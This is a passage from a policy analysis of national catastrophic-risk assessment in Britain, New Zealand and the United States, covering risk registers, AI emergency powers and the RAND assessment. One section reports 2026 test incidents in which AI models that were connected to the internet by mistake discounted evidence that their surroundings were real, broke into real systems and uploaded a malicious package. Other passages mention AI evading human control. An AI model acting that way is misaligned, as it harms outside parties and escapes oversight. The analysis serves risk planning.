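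### Should AI count as an acute risk?

The government plans for consequences that different risks share, which is a good argument against a separate entry for AI. If an attack cuts off a city's water, the water company needs tankers whether a person or an AI system planned it. A general AI entry would also overlap with much of the register, since AI could contribute to cyber attacks, biological attacks, disinformation and accidents in almost any industry. Each of these already has a department that knows the subject.

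Loss of control overlaps less with other entries, but it is very hard to score. The House of Lords Library describes the routes to it as theoretical and says nobody is sure how likely it is or how bad it would be. Officials asked to write a "challenging yet plausible" scenario would have no past cases to work from.

This second argument is weaker than it looks, because officials have already written a scenario for "disease X" without knowing what the disease will be. They assumed that a certain share of the population would fall ill and worked out the consequences. They could do something similar for an AI system that disrupts several essential services for two weeks.

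The best argument for a separate entry is that an AI emergency would need a different response. If an AI system disrupted a water company, sending water tankers would not stop it from moving on to the next one. Someone would have to identify the model, reach the company that runs it and get the model restricted or switched off, probably within hours and perhaps in another country. In 2022 the Cabinet Office accepted that a risk deserves an extra scenario where the response would differ, so an AI emergency seems to qualify for one.

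Climate change is also a chronic risk, but the floods, heatwaves and storms that cause most of its sudden damage each have an entry. The entries for cyber attacks and interference in democracy similarly cover the sudden damage from people misusing AI. No equivalent entry covers harm that an AI system does without anyone intending it. CLTR's complaint that AI was missing from the acute risks was therefore too broad by 2026, but it still holds for this unintended harm.

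An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers while trying to complete a harmless task would not fit the existing method well, because officials assess attacks and accidents in different ways and over different periods. The agent behaves like an attacker, but no person intended an attack. Officials would have to choose a method and a time period before they could score the risk, and it isn't obvious which department would be responsible for the result.

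This was a hypothetical problem until 2026. That summer Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had got into real systems during security tests, and the government's AI Security Institute published a report on an AI agent's unsanctioned behaviour in the institute's own cyber testing. Public Digital's *What the AISI incident teaches us about modern cyber resilience* (2026) praised all three for their openness. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases. Its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on with the task. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

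These incidents were tiny as emergencies. The lowest impact score starts at one death or a few million pounds, and nothing suggests that any of the four cases came near it. They also happened in tests that asked the models to hack something, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent doing office work would do the same. But a reasonable worst-case scenario only has to be plausible, and after these incidents it is hard to argue that an AI system breaking into real infrastructure without instructions is implausible. It is still uncertain how much damage such a system could do before someone stopped it.

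The 2026 register is partly excusable because the government published it on 14 July, about two weeks before Anthropic's first disclosure. Officials now update the NSRA whenever the evidence changes, so they have not had to wait for the next edition to respond and may already have added something to the classified version.

Other parts of the state had been using stronger language for some time. In a Lords exchange in January 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a member quoted the head of MI5 on AI systems that might evade human control, and the AI Security Institute on a loss of control that could be "catastrophic" and "irreversible". Such a loss of control could come about gradually, but most people would call the result an emergency. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China already classes AI security incidents alongside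 natural disasters in its emergency planning, and in September 2025 a national standards committee issued a guide to responding to incidents in generative AI services.

### Powers to intervene

An entry on the register would not alone give ministers a way to stop an AI system. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) pointed out in November that the AI Security Institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model for testing and depends on developers' goodwill.

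Some MPs tried to create emergency powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. An amendment from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, published by the campaign group ControlAI in *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would let regulations give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an AI emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the target as systems that pose a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. But a model used in Britain may run on computers abroad, where a British shutdown order has no force. CLTR's proposal to direct the company itself would work better in that case, provided the company had something to lose in Britain.

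By September ministers were exploring powers of their own to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security, according to Howse (2026) in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. On 12 October the government announced a package of defences against AI risks. It includes changes to the law and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to Muncaster (2026) in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. This is the closest the government has come to CLTR's 2025 package.

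The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, took a stronger tone on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by his office. He called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on human oversight, independent checks and disclosure of risks and incidents. The Prime Minister's Office also published a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent Burnham the day before.

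It is odd for a Prime Minister to warn of a possible tipping point in AI when the national register describes it as a gradual challenge. The two positions are compatible if Burnham wants to prevent a loss of control by treaty while officials plan for its effects under other headings. But a treaty takes years to negotiate, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). CLTR had expected that bill to contain the emergency powers. Unless ministers put them in another law, Britain could face an AI emergency in the meantime with roughly the powers it had in 2025.

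### Which requests succeeded

| Request | Position by December 2026 | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Track AI progress (2021) | AI Security Institute, central risk team, official scenarios for 2030 | Adopted |
| AI experts across government (2021) | Many specialists, mostly in one institute | Adopted in altered form |
| No AI in nuclear command (2021) | Promise of human control over nuclear decisions | Adopted in altered form |
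| AI among the acute risks (2023) | Departments must show how AI worsens other risks | Adopted in altered form |
| Reporting of AI incidents (2024) | Part of the agreement Britain will seek through the G20 | Considered |
| Emergency powers over AI companies (2025) | Ministers exploring powers to restrict access | Considered |
| A published AI Security Strategy (2025) | No commitment in a minister's answer of March 2026 | Considered but not adopted |

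The government has gone far beyond the request to track progress. Ord and colleagues wanted £600,000 a year, and the AI Security Institute's fund for alignment research alone will distribute up to £27 million. Officials have also written five scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from a "slow burn" to a take-off. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, they intend these as a shared baseline for planning across government. The scenarios would be a natural starting point for an entry on the register.

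In 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised, in a joint paper on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to keep humans in control of all actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise still allows AI to help, for example by sorting warning data. *Future Proof* wanted to rule out such help. The requests on stress-testing and the definition of autonomous weapons were matters for the Ministry of Defence and played no further part in the argument about the register.

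The researchers' influence is easier to trace here than on most of the register's rules, because one of them now works at the centre of government. On 23 September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce. Leung contributed to *Future Proof* and is now one of the people with technical knowledge of AI that the report wanted inside government. This does not prove that the report caused any particular policy, and Leung's later work probably counted for more than a chapter from 2021.

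## New Zealand: proposals to add global catastrophes to the national assessment

In New Zealand, the case for adding global catastrophes to the national assessment comes mostly from Matt Boyd, who founded the research company Adapt Research, and Nick Wilson, a professor of public health at the University of Otago. In *Policy Quarterly*, Boyd and Wilson (2021) proposed a central, apolitical and transparent body to govern catastrophic and existential risks. They have also backed a Chief Risk Officer and the three lines of defence, as Ord did in Britain.

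### How the assumptions change the ranking

In *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk* (2023), a paper in the journal *Risk Analysis*, Boyd and Wilson invented six risks with different probabilities and death tolls. They ranked these by expected deaths, meaning the number of deaths multiplied by the chance of the event, and then varied four assumptions:

- the scenario (a challenging one or the worst case)
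- the time horizon (one year or 50)
- the discount rate on future harm (0% or 3% a year)
- the decision rule, which turns the estimates into an order of priority

The order of the risks changed in seven of the eight analyses. A government could therefore change its priorities without learning anything new about the risks, and readers of its register would not know why.

An example with invented figures shows that the four assumptions don't all work in the same way. Suppose that each year a flood has a 1 in 10 chance of killing 100 people, and a huge eruption has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 50,000. Suppose also that nobody can make a particular engineered disease for the next 20 years, but after that it has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of killing 100,000. The table gives the expected deaths, with and without a 3% discount for each year of delay.

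| | 5 years | 5 years, discounted | 50 years | 50 years, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 50 | 46 | 500 | 257 |
| Eruption | 25 | 23 | 250 | 129 |
| Engineered disease | 0 | 0 | 600 | 217 |

The flood is twice as bad as the eruption in every column, because neither a longer horizon nor discounting changes the order of risks whose yearly chances are constant. The disease ranks last over five years and first over 50, but discounting moves it back below the flood because all its deaths come late.

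The time horizon can also change how steady risks rank if officials count each disaster only once, as the British register does when it scores the chance that a disaster happens at least once. Counted this way, the flood has 41 expected deaths over five years and the eruption has 25. Over 50 years, the flood is almost certain but still counts as only 100 deaths, while the eruption's total rises to about 249. Reformers should be wary of this result, since the eruption moves ahead only because the method ignores every flood after the first.

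A different decision rule can change the ranking over any period. A government that ranks risks by their worst outcome will put the eruption above the flood. A government will also do so if it gives each death in the eruption more than twice the weight of a death in the flood, on the view that deaths in one very large disaster are worse than the same number spread out.

The choice of scenario can matter just as much. Suppose a worse version of the eruption is ten times less likely but kills two million people. It would average 20 deaths a year, four times as many as the version in the table, so officials who set it aside as too unlikely would leave out most of the risk.

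Boyd and Wilson also object to the usual chart of likelihood against impact. Two of their hypothetical risks fall in the same high-priority corner, though one has 20 times the expected deaths of the other. They would replace the chart with a ranking by expected harm, after experts and the public had debated the assumptions using an online tool.

The estimates may not be good enough for such a ranking. Boyd and Wilson point out that Switzerland put the yearly chance of a severe solar storm at 1 in 80 in 2015 and 1 in 1,700 in 2020, which would cut its expected harm by a factor of 21. They argue from this that governments already include risks they can't estimate well, so uncertainty is no reason to leave out global catastrophes. They are right, but the same example is also a reason to distrust a precise ranking and use broad bands instead.

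### What the assessments leave out

Boyd and Wilson examined five national risk assessments and found few or no global catastrophic risks in each. Kevin Kohler, a researcher in Zurich, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing nine assessments. Norway's assessment mentioned in one sentence that a large eruption could cool the Earth by several degrees, but it did not describe the effects of that cooling on the world.

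The omission isn't always due to low probability. An eruption like that of Mount Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, which caused famine in many countries, has about a 1 in 625 chance of happening each year, 160 times the threshold British officials used for natural hazards in 2019. Yet according to Boyd and Wilson, neither the British nor the Swiss assessment mentions the chance of such an eruption elsewhere in the world.

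Boyd and Wilson also claim that several existential risks each have more expected deaths a year than all the usual natural hazards combined, even if a government counts only people alive today. If so, officials do not need to value the distant future to take these risks seriously. They think arguments about future generations may even make it harder to get these risks onto the agenda.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC), which runs New Zealand's national risk system, led the 2025 briefing *Building New Zealand’s Long-term Resilience to Hazards* with the Ministry for the Environment. The briefing estimates that a 1-in-500-year tsunami would kill 33,000 people, or 66 a year on average. As a rough comparison, an event that killed all 5.3 million New Zealanders would have the same average if its yearly chance were about 1 in 80,000. Most existential-risk researchers would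 put the total risk far above that.

The claim is less secure if the comparison includes pandemics. The briefing describes a severe pandemic that would occur about once in 200 years and could kill 375,000–450,000 people without mitigation, or about 2,000 deaths a year on average. To match that, an event that killed everyone would need a yearly chance of about 1 in 2,600. Ord's estimate for AI is higher, but many people would consider it much too high.

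### Why an island worries about trade

A nuclear war in the northern hemisphere could stop ships from reaching New Zealand for years, even if no buildings there were damaged. Boyd and Wilson studied this risk with colleagues in the Aotearoa NZ Catastrophe Resilience Project (NZCat), which Boyd, in *Submission to the New Zealand Government*, describes as independent and philanthropically funded. Its 2023 report, *Aotearoa NZ, Global Catastrophe, and Resilience Options*, identified major risks to the country from such a war, including a long breakdown in trade and nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and reduces harvests.

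New Zealand exports so much food that it might survive the loss of sunlight alone. Wilson, Marnie Prickett and Boyd found that the country could still produce more food than it needed in a nuclear winter, according to RNZ's *Nuclear winter wouldn't stop NZ producing enough food to feed itself* (2023). Even if production fell by 61%, the food it now exports would supply about one and a half times what New Zealanders eat.

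A lack of imports could put New Zealand's farming at risk of collapse, because farm machinery needs imported fuel and many spare parts that the country can't make. An official would see this danger only by examining what farms depend on, since looking only at direct damage or only at harvests would suggest that the country was fairly safe.

New Zealand's Planning Council published a study of life after nuclear war in 1987. In a policy brief updating that work, the Toda Peace Institute pointed out that a severe pandemic or a global financial collapse could expose the same weaknesses, including vulnerability to a sudden loss of trade.

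Fuel stored in case of nuclear war would also help if an eruption closed Asian ports, or in a crisis like the one in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. These disruptions differ mainly in how long they last. A reserve might be enough for a blocked strait, but if trade stopped for years, New Zealand would need to make its own fuel. Boyd and Wilson suggest biofuel from canola, tallow or wood.

NZCat's two most urgent recommendations were a comprehensive national risk assessment that explicitly included global catastrophes, and an updated National Fuel Plan with figures for how much fuel each critical sector needs and how the country would supply it. The Public Health Communication Centre (PHCC) had published a call for a national assessment of nuclear war soon after Russia invaded Ukraine.

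### The 2025 critique

In August 2025 the government published a draft of its briefing on long-term resilience to hazards. Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, praised its emphasis on prevention but thought it focused too much on familiar local hazards. The missing risks they listed included nuclear war, engineered pandemics, failures of advanced AI, worldwide food shortages and large eruptions abroad.

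They proposed that the law define people's basic needs, such as water, food, energy, transport and communications, and require the state to keep meeting them indefinitely during a global catastrophe. Each would need a "Plan B" that could provide a bare minimum if the main system failed. Examples include local fuel production, more resilient transport between the two main islands and backup communications. They also wanted an independent Chief Risk Officer or parliamentary commissioner, and cited their own survey, in which 56–63% of the public supported such institutional reforms.

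These proposals are more useful than the theory around them. The article lists 14 "global systemic stresses", from great-power rivalry to pollution and inequality, any of which might help turn a shock into a collapse. This may well be true, but the view is so broad that almost any policy could count as resilience. It also gives a department little idea of where to start, whereas a diesel shortage is much easier to plan for.

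Boyd and Wilson also overstate how seriously other countries take global catastrophes. They say that taking such risks seriously has become standard practice among comparable nations, and cite Britain's register as one example. But that register has no scenario for a global food shortage or an engineered pandemic, and their own 2023 review found few global catastrophes in any assessment.

### Why New Zealand had no public risk report

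New Zealand's register was largely secret for years. In reply to an official information request, DPMC (2023) explained that officials had drafted a public National Risk Report in 2018 and given it to ministers, who never formally endorsed it. Officials considered another in 2021, but a national security briefing took its place. The department released the 2018 draft in December 2022, only after another information request, and warned that it was badly out of date.

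The letter gives several legal grounds for withholding other material, including defence, international relations, and officials' ability to give frank advice. As in Britain, secrecy is harder to justify for a distant catastrophe than for an attack, because households and companies would have to cope with the shortages themselves. RNZ (2022) reported that New Zealanders could not find out whether there was a national plan for nuclear war, because the answer was classified.

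By August 2023, DPMC had put some information about the register on its website and said it wanted to be more open, in line with the inquiry into the 2019 Christchurch terrorist attack.

### The new framework

Cabinet approved a National Risk and Resilience Framework in late 2024. The supporting paper, DPMC's *National Risk and Resilience* (2025), submitted in the name of Prime Minister Christopher Luxon, made a mainly economic case. It estimated that responding to and recovering from natural hazards had cost more than 4% of GDP a year over two decades. It also criticised central government for repeatedly setting up expensive funds after each disaster, which gave owners and councils less reason to reduce their own risks.

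These reasons help explain why official documents concentrate on earthquakes and storms. A government that wants to reduce a bill it pays every few years will naturally start with the events that cause it. But the same reasoning can also apply to rarer disasters. In September 2025 Luxon told ministers in a follow-up paper, DPMC's *National Risk and Resilience* (2025), that several plausible catastrophes could each cost NZ$100–400 billion, not counting deaths and injuries. That is very roughly a quarter to nearly all of the country's yearly output.

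Luxon also said significant risks could go unmanaged because no agency had overall responsibility for them. Ministers agreed to replace four overlapping roles with two. One agency coordinates the long-term approach to a risk, and one prepares for and leads the response to an emergency. Ministers also created a National Resilience Board to oversee all national risks. Because DPMC's chief executive chairs the board, it provides the central coordination Boyd and Wilson wanted but not the independence.

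NZCat made a submission to a government consultation on strengthening critical infrastructure. In early 2025 the government stopped what was apparently the same programme "in its current form" (RNZ, 2025). DPMC said the feedback would inform later work where applicable.

### From the draft briefing to the final version

The final briefing came out in November 2025, and a parliamentary committee examined it the following February. In April, *Substantial progress on national resilience briefing* (Boyd and Wilson, 2026) compared the final version with the draft. Officials had added the global effects of a Tambora-scale eruption, more on public participation, and a section on strengths such as domestic food production. They had also included access to food, shelter, water and electricity in their account of resilience, though this is much weaker than a legal duty to provide them.

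Boyd and Wilson had asked for changes like these in their submission on the draft, so there is better evidence of influence here than in most of the British cases. It is not proof, because officials thanked everyone who had given feedback and may have heard the same points from others.

The severe pandemic scenario in the DPMC and Ministry for the Environment briefing is also much worse than Britain's, killing about 7–8% of the population compared with 1.25%. The same death rate worldwide would kill around 600 million people. Since 2023, CLTR has been asking Britain to publish a worse pandemic scenario, and New Zealand's example suggests that a government can do so without much difficulty.

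However, the briefing is not government policy, and the register at the end of it is much less detailed than Britain's. The register describes 25 national risks (14 hazards and 11 security threats) but gives no likelihoods or worked scenarios. Its coverage is better than Britain's in one respect, because its main list includes a joint entry for AI and biotechnology. That entry covers the technologies' adoption and misuse, with examples such as automated cyber attacks, but does not mention loss of control.

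The register has no separate entry for nuclear war. Its entry on armed conflict focuses on wars to which New Zealand decides to commit forces or other national capabilities, so a war between distant powers could fall outside it. But the register does list "major trade disruption", with possible causes including armed conflict, pandemics and financial crises, so it already includes the consequence that matters most to Boyd and Wilson. Adding a scenario in which imports stop for several years would meet much of their request without a new entry for nuclear war, though planners would also have to allow for poor harvests.

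Officials limited the briefing to hazards and referred readers to the 2023 briefing for security threats. Boyd and Wilson find this administratively understandable but object that the security briefing discusses global crises only in general terms. Neither briefing deals with liquid fuel, apart from a single phrase in the register, an omission that was awkward by the time of the Hormuz crisis.

| Request | Position by June 2026 | Uptake |
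|---|---|---|
| Assess global catastrophes explicitly | Tambora-scale eruption added to the briefing; no public assessment of nuclear war | Adopted in altered form |
| Updated fuel plan with quantities | A National Fuel Plan dates from 2024 | Unclear |
| Detailed public register | Short descriptions of 25 risks | Adopted in altered form |
| Independent commissioner or Chief Risk Officer | National Resilience Board of officials | Adopted in altered form |

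The 2024 fuel plan appears in the McGuinness Institute's *Examination of the Emergency Response and the Crisis Response within the NRS* (2025). In April 2026, Boyd and Wilson still called for an updated plan, so they presumably did not think the 2024 one was enough.

The government has made planning for "catastrophic risks" one of its three priorities under the framework. As in Britain, the term seems to include national disasters as well as global ones. The National Emergency Management Agency's *Catastrophic event handbook* assigns roles for responding to any extreme disaster, whatever its cause. This flexibility is useful, but somebody would still need to have stored or made fuel beforehand to replace imported diesel.

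Boyd and Wilson now want a public list of possible measures alongside the list of risks, so that people can debate what to build and pay for. Officials may already have part of such a list, because DPMC's *National Risk and Resilience Framework* (2026) requires the register to identify gaps in how the country manages its risks and the priority actions to fix them. The version of the register printed with the briefing includes neither the gaps nor the actions.

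## The United States: a law requiring a catastrophic risk assessment

In December 2022, the US Congress required the federal government to assess the risk of global catastrophes, which Boyd and Wilson could only ask New Zealand's government to do. The requirement is in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which takes up a few pages of the defence authorisation act for 2023. Members of Congress often attach unrelated measures to this long annual law.

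### What the law requires

The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the department's disaster agency, must coordinate the assessment. The U.S. Code lists the officials they must involve, including the National Security Adviser and the heads of NASA and the National Science Foundation. The first report to Congress was due by 23 December 2023, and another is due every ten years.

Each report must include expert estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood separate from consequences. The 30-year horizon is twice what the House of Lords committee wanted and slightly longer than CLTR's 15 to 25 years. The report must list possible threats, including very unlikely ones, so the law has no equivalent of Britain's 1 in 100,000 threshold. For the most worrying threats, it must give separate estimates where these are "reasonably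 feasible and credible". It must also forecast whether the overall risk will rise or fall over ten years.

The Act defines an existential risk as one that could result in human extinction. This definition is narrower than CSER's and easier to apply. The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It sets no minimum number of deaths, so officials have a lot of freedom to decide what qualifies.

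The Act then requires a response strategy, added as an annex to each of the federal government's main operational plans. This part uses a third term, "catastrophic incident", which covers any disaster that causes extraordinary casualties or disruption in an area. A bad enough hurricane would count, but the planners have to assume conditions that few hurricanes would cause: several levels of critical infrastructure have failed, state and local governments are largely out of action, and the armed forces can't help much. A plan that worked under those assumptions would be useful after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption, and it would be much more demanding than anything the British government has published.

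The U.S. Code sets no deadline for the annex, which weakens the requirements that follow it. FEMA must hold an exercise within a year of adding the annex, and the department must report to Congress within a year of the exercise, so neither deadline starts if nobody writes the annex. The Act also doesn't require a plan for preventing a catastrophe, the only kind of plan that helps against extinction.

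### What Congress took out

The Senate committee's version was stronger (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, 2022).

| | Senate committee's bill | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The President, through a new interagency committee | Secretary of Homeland Security, with FEMA |
| Intelligence officials | Director of National Intelligence and National Intelligence Council | Neither is on the list |
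| Report to Congress | Unclassified, with an optional secret version | No rule on secrecy |
| Plans to keep the government running | A second report on whether they are adequate | No such report |
| Response strategy | Public, with an optional secret annex | No duty to publish |

Moving the work from the White House to a single department probably mattered most. The Secretary of Homeland Security cannot give orders to the Pentagon or the health department, and the Act gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate. Britain's Head of Resilience has much the same problem. The Congressional Budget Office did not estimate what the assessment and exercise would cost, and the Act provides no money for them.

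Leaving out the National Intelligence Council was odd, because its 2021 forecast discussed existential threats and the Senate committee cited that forecast as a reason for the bill.

### Who pressed for it

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill in June 2022. In the committee's press release, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared for Catastrophic Risks*, Portman said Covid-19 had revealed deadly risks the country was unprepared for, and gave runaway uses of AI as another example. Michael McCaul and Dina Titus, also a Republican and a Democrat, sponsored a House version. In October, senators tried to attach the bill to the defence act (Congressional Record, 2022).

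Several people outside Congress supported the bill. Carson and Rogers (2022), in *Ignoring global catastrophic risk threatens American national security*, urged Congress to pass it that year. Both were former House members, and Rogers had chaired the House intelligence committee. They particularly wanted a review of the plans for keeping the government running after a disaster, which they called the "last line of defense", but Congress removed that review from the bill.

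The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* compared the $16 trillion that Covid-19 cost the country with the $65 billion the White House wanted for preventing the next pandemic. The comparison is a good argument for funding pandemic prevention, but a weaker one for studying asteroids.

ProPublica's *Lobbying by Action Fund on Technology & Emerging Risk* records that the group lobbied on both the Senate and House bills. Its lobbyists included Rogers's former chief of staff and a former FEMA official who had been seconded to the Senate committee. The filings do not show what effect the lobbying had.

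None of this can be traced to the British proposals. The Senate committee cited the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, and the National Intelligence Council, but no British author. The simplest explanation is that Covid-19 gave people in both countries the same opportunity. British influence is easier to find in the assessment that followed, which discusses Nick Bostrom's and Toby Ord's definitions of existential risk and cites Haydn Belfield of CSER on the collapse of civilisation.

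### What RAND found

The Department of Homeland Security gave the work to a research centre that RAND runs for it. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six hazards: asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI. It is based on published research and uses no classified material, so it is probably least complete on nuclear war and biological attacks, where governments know things they don't publish.

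The table gives the likelihoods in their summary. The 30-year figures are calculated from these, assuming that the yearly chance stays constant.

| Hazard | RAND's estimate | Over 30 years | Trend over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km wide (global devastation) | once in 10 million years | 0.0003% | steady or falling |
| Supervolcano | once in 15,000 years | 0.2% | steady or falling |
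| Nuclear war | negligible to over 80% this century | up to 38% or more | rising |
| Climate change | under 1% for warming above 4°C | | rising |
| Pandemic | no figure | | rising |
| AI | "deeply uncertain" | | apparently rising, by an unknown amount |

The volcano figure is a problem for the British system because it is nearly seven times the 2019 inclusion threshold, which Hilton thought might exclude such an eruption. The asteroid is a hundred times too unlikely to meet the threshold, so the Cabinet Office's example of a meteor strike still holds.

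The climate figure of "under 1%" is the chance of reaching a particular temperature. Laybourn and colleagues' work on Atlantic currents suggests that the harm could be severe at lower temperatures, so reading the figure as the chance of any climate catastrophe would be badly misleading.

Willis and colleagues divided consequences into four categories: deaths, damage to ecosystems, damage to economies and governments, and loss of human capability, which includes health and people's control over their surroundings. The last two cover a catastrophe that kills relatively few people but leaves no functioning government. The scale for deaths runs from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more". Every scenario on the British register would fall in the lowest band if only deaths in Britain were counted.

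They had high confidence in only two statements about what happens after a disaster, that people recover from events that are not catastrophic and that nobody recovers from extinction. They had medium confidence in their understanding of recovery from a catastrophe, because there is some historical evidence. They had low confidence about how a catastrophe might lead to the collapse of civilisation, or how a collapse might lead to extinction. The line between global catastrophic and existential risk, which CSER wanted governments to define, depends on these steps.

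### The missing total

The list of tasks that Willis and colleagues took on omits the Act's first item, an estimate of the total risk over 30 years, and their summary includes no such figure. They explain that evidence for many of the probabilities is sparse, partly because some of the threats are entirely new, and that nobody can know the true probability of a nuclear war.

Even a rough total is hard to estimate. The two natural hazards in the table contribute about 0.2%. Nuclear war could add anywhere from nothing to 38 percentage points, depending on the estimate, and some of those estimates would include a small war that was not a global catastrophe. Pandemics and AI would widen the range further. A total between 0.2% and 40% is not much use for setting a budget.

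Still, it would have shown Congress that nearly all of the uncertainty, and perhaps nearly all of the risk, comes from things people do. The Act also required only "expert estimates", which existed. In *Forecasting Existential Risks*, a 2023 study that RAND cites, Karger and colleagues reported a tournament in which the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 20%, while experienced forecasters put it at 9%. RAND could have reported both numbers with a warning that little evidence supported them. Congress applied the qualification about feasible and credible estimates to individual threats, not to the total.

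Willis and colleagues plotted the quality of the evidence against how much of the world would suffer, instead of the usual likelihood against impact. They recommended plans and strategies where the evidence is adequate, more research to reduce uncertainty, and adaptable strategies for uncertainty that research can't remove. This is better than the old British rule that let officials leave out a risk for lack of evidence, because a poorly understood threat stays on the chart. But the result may be similar, because a department with little money could write plans for volcanoes, which scientists understand fairly well, and only commission research on engineered pathogens, which are probably far more dangerous.

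### The treatment of AI

Willis and colleagues think AI could amplify other catastrophic risks, such as nuclear war and pandemics. They also think AI systems could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and might disempower humans. They found little empirical evidence on how likely or how bad any of this would be, and little rigorous modelling.

They deliberately count slow harm as well as sudden disaster. If people keep building AI into critical infrastructure, the damage could accumulate until a civilisation collapses. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), co-author Benjamin Boudreaux compared this to climate change and called it a possible "slow-moving catastrophe". Assessing slow and sudden harm together avoids the gap between Britain's risk register and its Chronic Risks Analysis.

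The suggested precautions mostly concern prevention and control. Developers could make systems safer or pause until safety protocols exist. Humans could keep oversight of high-risk decisions, monitor systems after release, and retain the ability to undo changes. The assessment describes response and recovery planning as "not applicable" because nobody knows how an AI catastrophe would unfold.

This seems wrong. The Act's planning assumptions include failed infrastructure and absent local government but not their cause, and people would need food and water whatever the cause. Somani and colleagues, also writing for RAND, called for loss-of-control plans only a year later. The evidence has also improved since 2024, because the break-ins during AI tests in 2026 give planners at least one pathway to work from.

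### After the assessment

RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced the study on 31 October 2024, ten months after the legal deadline. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, described it as the department's first assessment under the Act, but its official status is less clear. RAND wrote that the results would inform FEMA's response to the Act and did not necessarily reflect the department's opinion. The government therefore had much of the assessment requested in the Act without having to endorse any of the findings.

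RAND described its analysis as a foundation for the Act's other requirements, so the annex and the exercise were still to come. It is unclear what has happened to them since.

The annex has no deadline, so FEMA can easily postpone it while dealing with more immediate problems. President Trump set up a council in January 2025 to review the agency's future, and state emergency managers sent the council their own proposals that April, according to NEMA's *Legislative Update* (2025). They also worried that FEMA would run short of disaster money and have to restrict spending to immediate needs again. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* describes an agency that has to support more incidents than it used to, including larger and more complicated ones.

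The main new bill would make FEMA independent again. The Congressional Research Service's *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025* explains that Congress put FEMA inside the Department of Homeland Security after the September 2001 attacks and gave many of its functions to the Secretary. Under the bill, the heads of two separate agencies would share the catastrophic risk work, which might make it harder to say who was responsible.

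In a March 2025 executive order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, Trump also ordered officials to develop a National Risk Register within 240 days. It was to quantify natural and malicious risks to the nation's infrastructure and its users. RAND, by contrast, chose not to focus on probabilities. The order's wording covers a cyber attack on the grid well, but it might not cover a nuclear winter that ruined harvests abroad and left American infrastructure standing, or an AI accident, which is neither natural nor malicious.

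Interest has grown outside government. The charity Founders Pledge gave a grant of $550,000 to help launch Global Shield, which advocates for policy on global catastrophic risk. Members of Congress attended the group's summit in September 2024. Carson has since co-founded two political committees that back candidates who favour stricter AI rules, according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. But expectations of federal action seem modest. In another RAND report, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) suggested concentrating on the more promising measures that don't need the federal government.

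### A study every ten years or a standing register

A separate study can include dangers that a register tends to leave out. RAND could assess supervolcanoes without a department volunteering to own the risk, and without a scenario that hospitals could cope with. Its researchers could also spend pages on what they didn't know, whereas a British official has to produce two scores from 1 to 5. They had no plans of their own to defend, so they had little reason to make a risk look manageable. The British government got some of the same benefits from its separate assessment of ecosystem collapse.

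Without a catastrophic risk assessment, the routine American documents leave gaps. The *2024 National Preparedness Report* covers domestic preparedness and refers readers to the intelligence agencies for international threats. FEMA's national risk assessment covers the worst disasters but measures only their effects on the United States. An earlier method that RAND designed for the Department of Homeland Security was meant to be repeatable, but its summaries of individual hazards were not public.

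A register is better at getting somebody to act. In Britain, a particular department has to plan for each entry on the register. RAND's recommendations are addressed to "the United States and other countries", so no particular official is responsible if nothing happens. A register also requires somebody to compare rare disasters with floods and power cuts, though the rare disasters may still get less attention.

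The ten-year cycle suits some of the six hazards much better than others. The chance of a supereruption will be about the same in December 2033, when the next report is due, and a new study will mostly benefit from better geology. Willis and colleagues note that the risk of nuclear war can change quickly because it depends on human decisions, and the same is true of AI and engineered pathogens. Congress could keep volcanoes and asteroids on the ten-year cycle and require annual updates on nuclear war, AI and engineered pathogens. The Act already calls for proposals on how to assess these risks on an ongoing basis, so the department could suggest this change without a new law.
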